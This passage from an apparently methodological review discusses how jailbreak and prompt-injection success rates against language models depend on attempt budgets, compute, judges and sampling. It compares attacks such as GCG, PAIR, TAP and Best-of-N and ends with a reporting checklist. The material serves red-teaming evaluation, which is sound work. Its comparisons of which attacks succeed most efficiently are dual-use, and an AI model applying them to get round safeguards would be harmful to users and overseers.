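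The drifting exponent also gave better forecasts. Biroli fitted each method to at most 100 alterations per request, then predicted the share of requests that would still have no success at up to 10,000. Predictions from the drifting exponent were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution on the two Qwen models. The comparison is not quite even, because the drifting exponent method also used 300 responses to each alteration.

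Biroli attributes the exponential term to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once N is large enough for every request except the hardest to have succeeded, the remaining failure share is that request's (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests, which is purely exponential. Adding requests should delay this stage, since a larger set is likely to contain harder ones. When Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes, the exponential part began later in the larger subsets.

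This could explain the findings of Halder and colleagues without assuming a universal minimum p. A strong attack raises the chance of success on the hardest request, so the exponential stage begins within the number of attempts the tester can make. But Biroli did not test this on the attacks Halder and colleagues used, and states that the model does not cover methods such as GCG that refine a prompt step by step. Repeating the Halder experiment with more requests would help decide between the two explanations, because the exponential stage would stay at about the same N if there were a true minimum.

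Biroli's evidence is also limited, because most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. Biroli tried character changes like those in Best-of-N on only one model, with 100 alterations per request, so the runs of 10,000 attempts don't test the original attack directly.

The main judge was also unreliable. From a hand check of 500 responses, Biroli estimated that only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 labelled responses flagged by the main judge alone were harmful. A judge that wrongly flags about 1% of responses gives every request an apparent p of at least about 1%, which by itself produces an exponential stage. The drift in the exponent is better supported, because it appeared under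 both judges and at budgets where no single request dominated the average.

If the exponent rises with N, forecasts that hold it fixed should come out too low. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low on the models with high final rates, and SABER's prediction was below the measured rate in 9 of its 12 combinations. SABER's largest shortfall over a tenfold extrapolation was about 6 percentage points.

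## Reporting success against a stated budget

A comparison of two attacks is fair only if both have the same budget, and which attack does better may depend on that budget. Testers can show this by plotting success rates over a range of budgets instead of reporting a single figure. They still have to choose what to count as the budget, and success rates over many attempts have other problems too.

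### Equal calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the budget affects rankings by giving 11 existing attacks the same limit of 100 calls to the target model for each of 200 HarmBench requests. Each call produces one response, so a call here is the same as an attempt. An attack stopped working on a request once a classifier, Llama Guard 4, marked a response as harmful.

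Stopping early rules out the counting estimator described earlier, but this curve doesn't need it. The success rate for a budget of B calls is the share of requests that first succeeded by call B. This estimate is noisier because it uses a single run, but it works for attacks that adapt to earlier refusals, where the order of the attempts matters.

On Llama 3.1 8B, whether Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) or Best-of-N looked stronger depended on the budget. TAP uses a second language model to propose and refine prompts in a branching search. It succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

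The ranking at 100 calls also varied between targets. Best-of-N led TAP by 34 and 48.5 percentage points on two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but TAP led by 30.5 points on GPT-4o. A curve for one target therefore doesn't show which attack is better in general.

Counting only calls to the target model leaves out an attack's other computation. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, at 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target calls on average, but it called a second model many times to rewrite its prompts. He and colleagues count these attacker calls separately. Among the attacks that used a second model, none made both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls.

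Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. A rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a fixed fictional template with one response. When both could use at most five responses, the template's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

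### Counting computation

Some calls require much more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which don't depend on the hardware. Processing a text takes about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 trillion operations, or 1.6 TFLOPs, to process a 100-token prompt.

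By this formula, one step of GCG takes about 210 TFLOPs on such a model, because it tests 128 candidate changes to the prompt and computes a gradient. Generating a 250-token reply to a ready-made template takes about 4 TFLOPs. A budget of ten steps would allow ten of either, despite this difference in compute.

The researchers summarise each attack with a risk-compute curve. They run the attack for up to ten steps per request. For each step limit, they plot the share of requests that have succeeded on the vertical axis and the average computation used per request on the horizontal axis. The computation includes the target, any attacker model and the judge.

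From the curve they read off the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computation at the first step limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. If the attack never reaches half, the value is infinite. For the final version of Tulu 3 8B, an open-weight model whose last training stage (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, they report:

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | ASR within 10 steps |
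|---|---|---|
| GCG | 503.6 TFLOPs | 54% |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 72.4 TFLOPs | 79% |
| Ready-made templates | 25.7 TFLOPs | 90% |

GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as the templates. Comparing computation is most informative when the attacks have equal success rates. On the base version of Tulu 3, before any safety training, all three attacks reached 100% success within ten steps, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%.

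However, the absolute values look too low. Judging one response takes about 32 TFLOPs under the paper's formula, since the judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens. That alone is more than the 25.7 TFLOPs reported for the templates to reach 50%. The order of the attacks is more believable, because a GCG step takes several times as much compute as a template attempt, even with judging included. The ten-step limit also covers only the start of a GCG attack, which normally runs for hundreds of steps.

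Measuring the budget in FLOPs can also make a large model look safer than a small one simply because the large model takes more compute to run. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model is about 15 times the size, so most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had needed the same number of steps.

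The full curve can still show information that a single point leaves out. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked two versions of Qwen3-4B with PAIR, the version with extra safety training was more vulnerable than the other at low computation but less vulnerable at high computation.

He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs of a closed model. They also argue that a single total leaves out limits on access. An attacker can often buy more computation, but calls to someone else's model are subject to quotas and monitoring. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may therefore carry very different risks of detection.

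Target calls are the better common measure for attacks on a hosted model, where the tester can count them exactly. FLOPs are more useful for open-weight models, where the attacker runs all the computation and nobody limits the calls. Reporting both avoids having to convert calls into FLOPs.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) instead give less credit to successes that take more steps. A success counts for 1 − 0.2(K/N)², where K is the number of extra steps used and N is the maximum. This penalty lowered GCG's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. They recommend reporting the adjusted score beside the ordinary ASR, which is sensible because the penalty is arbitrary. Every PAIR success lost the full 20% for using all 20 of its steps, whereas a GCG success at step 125 of 250 would lose only 5%.

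### Spending the budget on samples

An attacker can use a fixed amount of computation to improve one prompt or to draw more responses. The 2023 comparison of one GCG response with 392 sampled responses did not give the two approaches equal computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to divide computation between them.

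One study ran five attacks that optimise prompts, including GCG and PAIR, on four open-weight models and 100 HarmBench requests. The researchers saved the prompt from every optimisation step and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7. They could then calculate the result of stopping the optimisation at any step and using the rest of the budget for sampling.

One optimisation step used as much computation as generating 35 to 392 extra responses, depending on the attack. Most attacks still used nearly all their computation on optimisation and generated a single greedy response at the end. Moving computation to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, and could match the original ASR with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

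It also changed which models looked safest. These are the results for GCG after 250 steps:

| Target model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra refusal training | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and less safe with 50. The last model was trained, as described earlier, to turn a harmful opening into a refusal. With one response it looks almost as safe as the model with circuit breakers, but with 50 it fails on nearly five times as many requests.

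When comparing models, Beyer and colleagues divide FLOPs by parameter count, which removes the advantage large models get from needing more compute to run. All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the best mix for a much larger model may be different.

### Problems with success rates over many attempts

As noted for Best-of-N, judge errors accumulate with the number of attempts. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses as successes, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses is 63%. Errors would accumulate more slowly if they clustered on certain requests, but a judge that seems accurate on single responses can still be too inaccurate for a large N.

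Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and drew 100 responses to each. With one response per request, none of the requests succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model with scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

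The increase from 0% to roughly 42% suggests that repeated sampling finds real failures, although the judge's errors account for a larger part of the 100%. One precaution is to check the successes again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success judged a second time. This removes false successes but cannot recover harmful responses that the first judge missed.

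The judge's temperature is another source of error. Monteuuis and colleagues asked judges for repeated verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, so it came from randomness in the judging. A temperature of 0 makes the judge's verdicts consistent, but not necessarily correct.

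A large N can also overstate how many independent attempts a tester has made. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 recorded attempts in one of their experiments amounted to one attempt repeated, because the prompt and random seed were fixed and the target's temperature was 0. The responses differed only because of small variations in how the server batched requests. The team then reran the whole set of experiments at temperature 1.

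As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median over requests and dividing by N. Their main experiments scored 0.97 to 1.00 after the correction. A low score suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high score is weak evidence of independence, since two responses that differ by one word count as distinct.

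A high ASR@N doesn't mean that an attack is reliable, as the repeated tests of successful Best-of-N prompts showed. Monteuuis and colleagues contrast success on any attempt with success on all of them. If a prompt works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, while the chance of ten successes is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. The chance of at least one success matters to someone who needs one harmful answer and can recognise it. The chance of success on every attempt matters more to someone who wants a prompt that others can reuse or needs a long series of answers without a refusal.

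Finally, few attackers can make thousands of attempts on a hosted model unnoticed. He et al. point to rate limits, abuse detection and account suspension, which make 10,000 attempts on one request less realistic than 20. But it is unclear how much protection these measures give, and Menon and Cheng acknowledge that they did not test any detection system. These measures also don't apply to someone running an open-weight model. And a rare failure can still occur often when millions of people use a model, even if each person asks only once.

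### What developers publish

Some developers already report results at several attempt counts, but the clearest examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. In a jailbreak, the user makes the harmful request directly. Success rates for the two attacks are not interchangeable, but both depend on the number of attempts.

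The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If every test case had the same 4.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The slower rise fits the pattern in Best-of-N, where some requests are much harder than others.

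Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also separates the results by setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts.

A 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 attempts in other tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt-injection score. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta's results did not show how success changed with more attempts.

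OpenAI's August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 gave average success rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports 0.05% for direct attacks on the Sol version and 3.77% for instructions hidden in other material. These averages don't determine the success rate over many attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the 3.77% rate could rise to as much as 98% or stay the same.

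The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes high rates of harmless responses to ordinary, single-turn harmful requests. Such a rate has the same ambiguity unless the card also states how many responses each request received and how the failures were distributed.

### What a comparable report needs

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a published ASR. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a shorter list centred on the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts required. Together with the problems above, these suggest that a report should include:

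- the exact requests, how the testers chose them, and the policy that makes them harmful;
- the target model's version, system prompt and decoding settings, including temperature;
- what counts as a success, and whether the percentage refers to requests or to individual responses;
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and score threshold, with its error rate against human labels for the complete N-attempt procedure;
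- the maximum number of target calls, the stopping rule, and separate counts of calls to attacker models and judges, with FLOPs where the testers can calculate them;
- the ASR at several budgets, including one attempt, with the number of attempts and successes for each request;
- the ASR for unaltered requests under the same settings and with the same number of attempts;
- the share of distinct responses, and how often a successful prompt works again;
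- the variation between repeated runs of the whole experiment.

The record for each request is especially useful because other researchers can apply the counting estimator to it or use it to forecast success rates at larger budgets with a method such as SABER. For an adaptive attack, they also need the order of the attempts.
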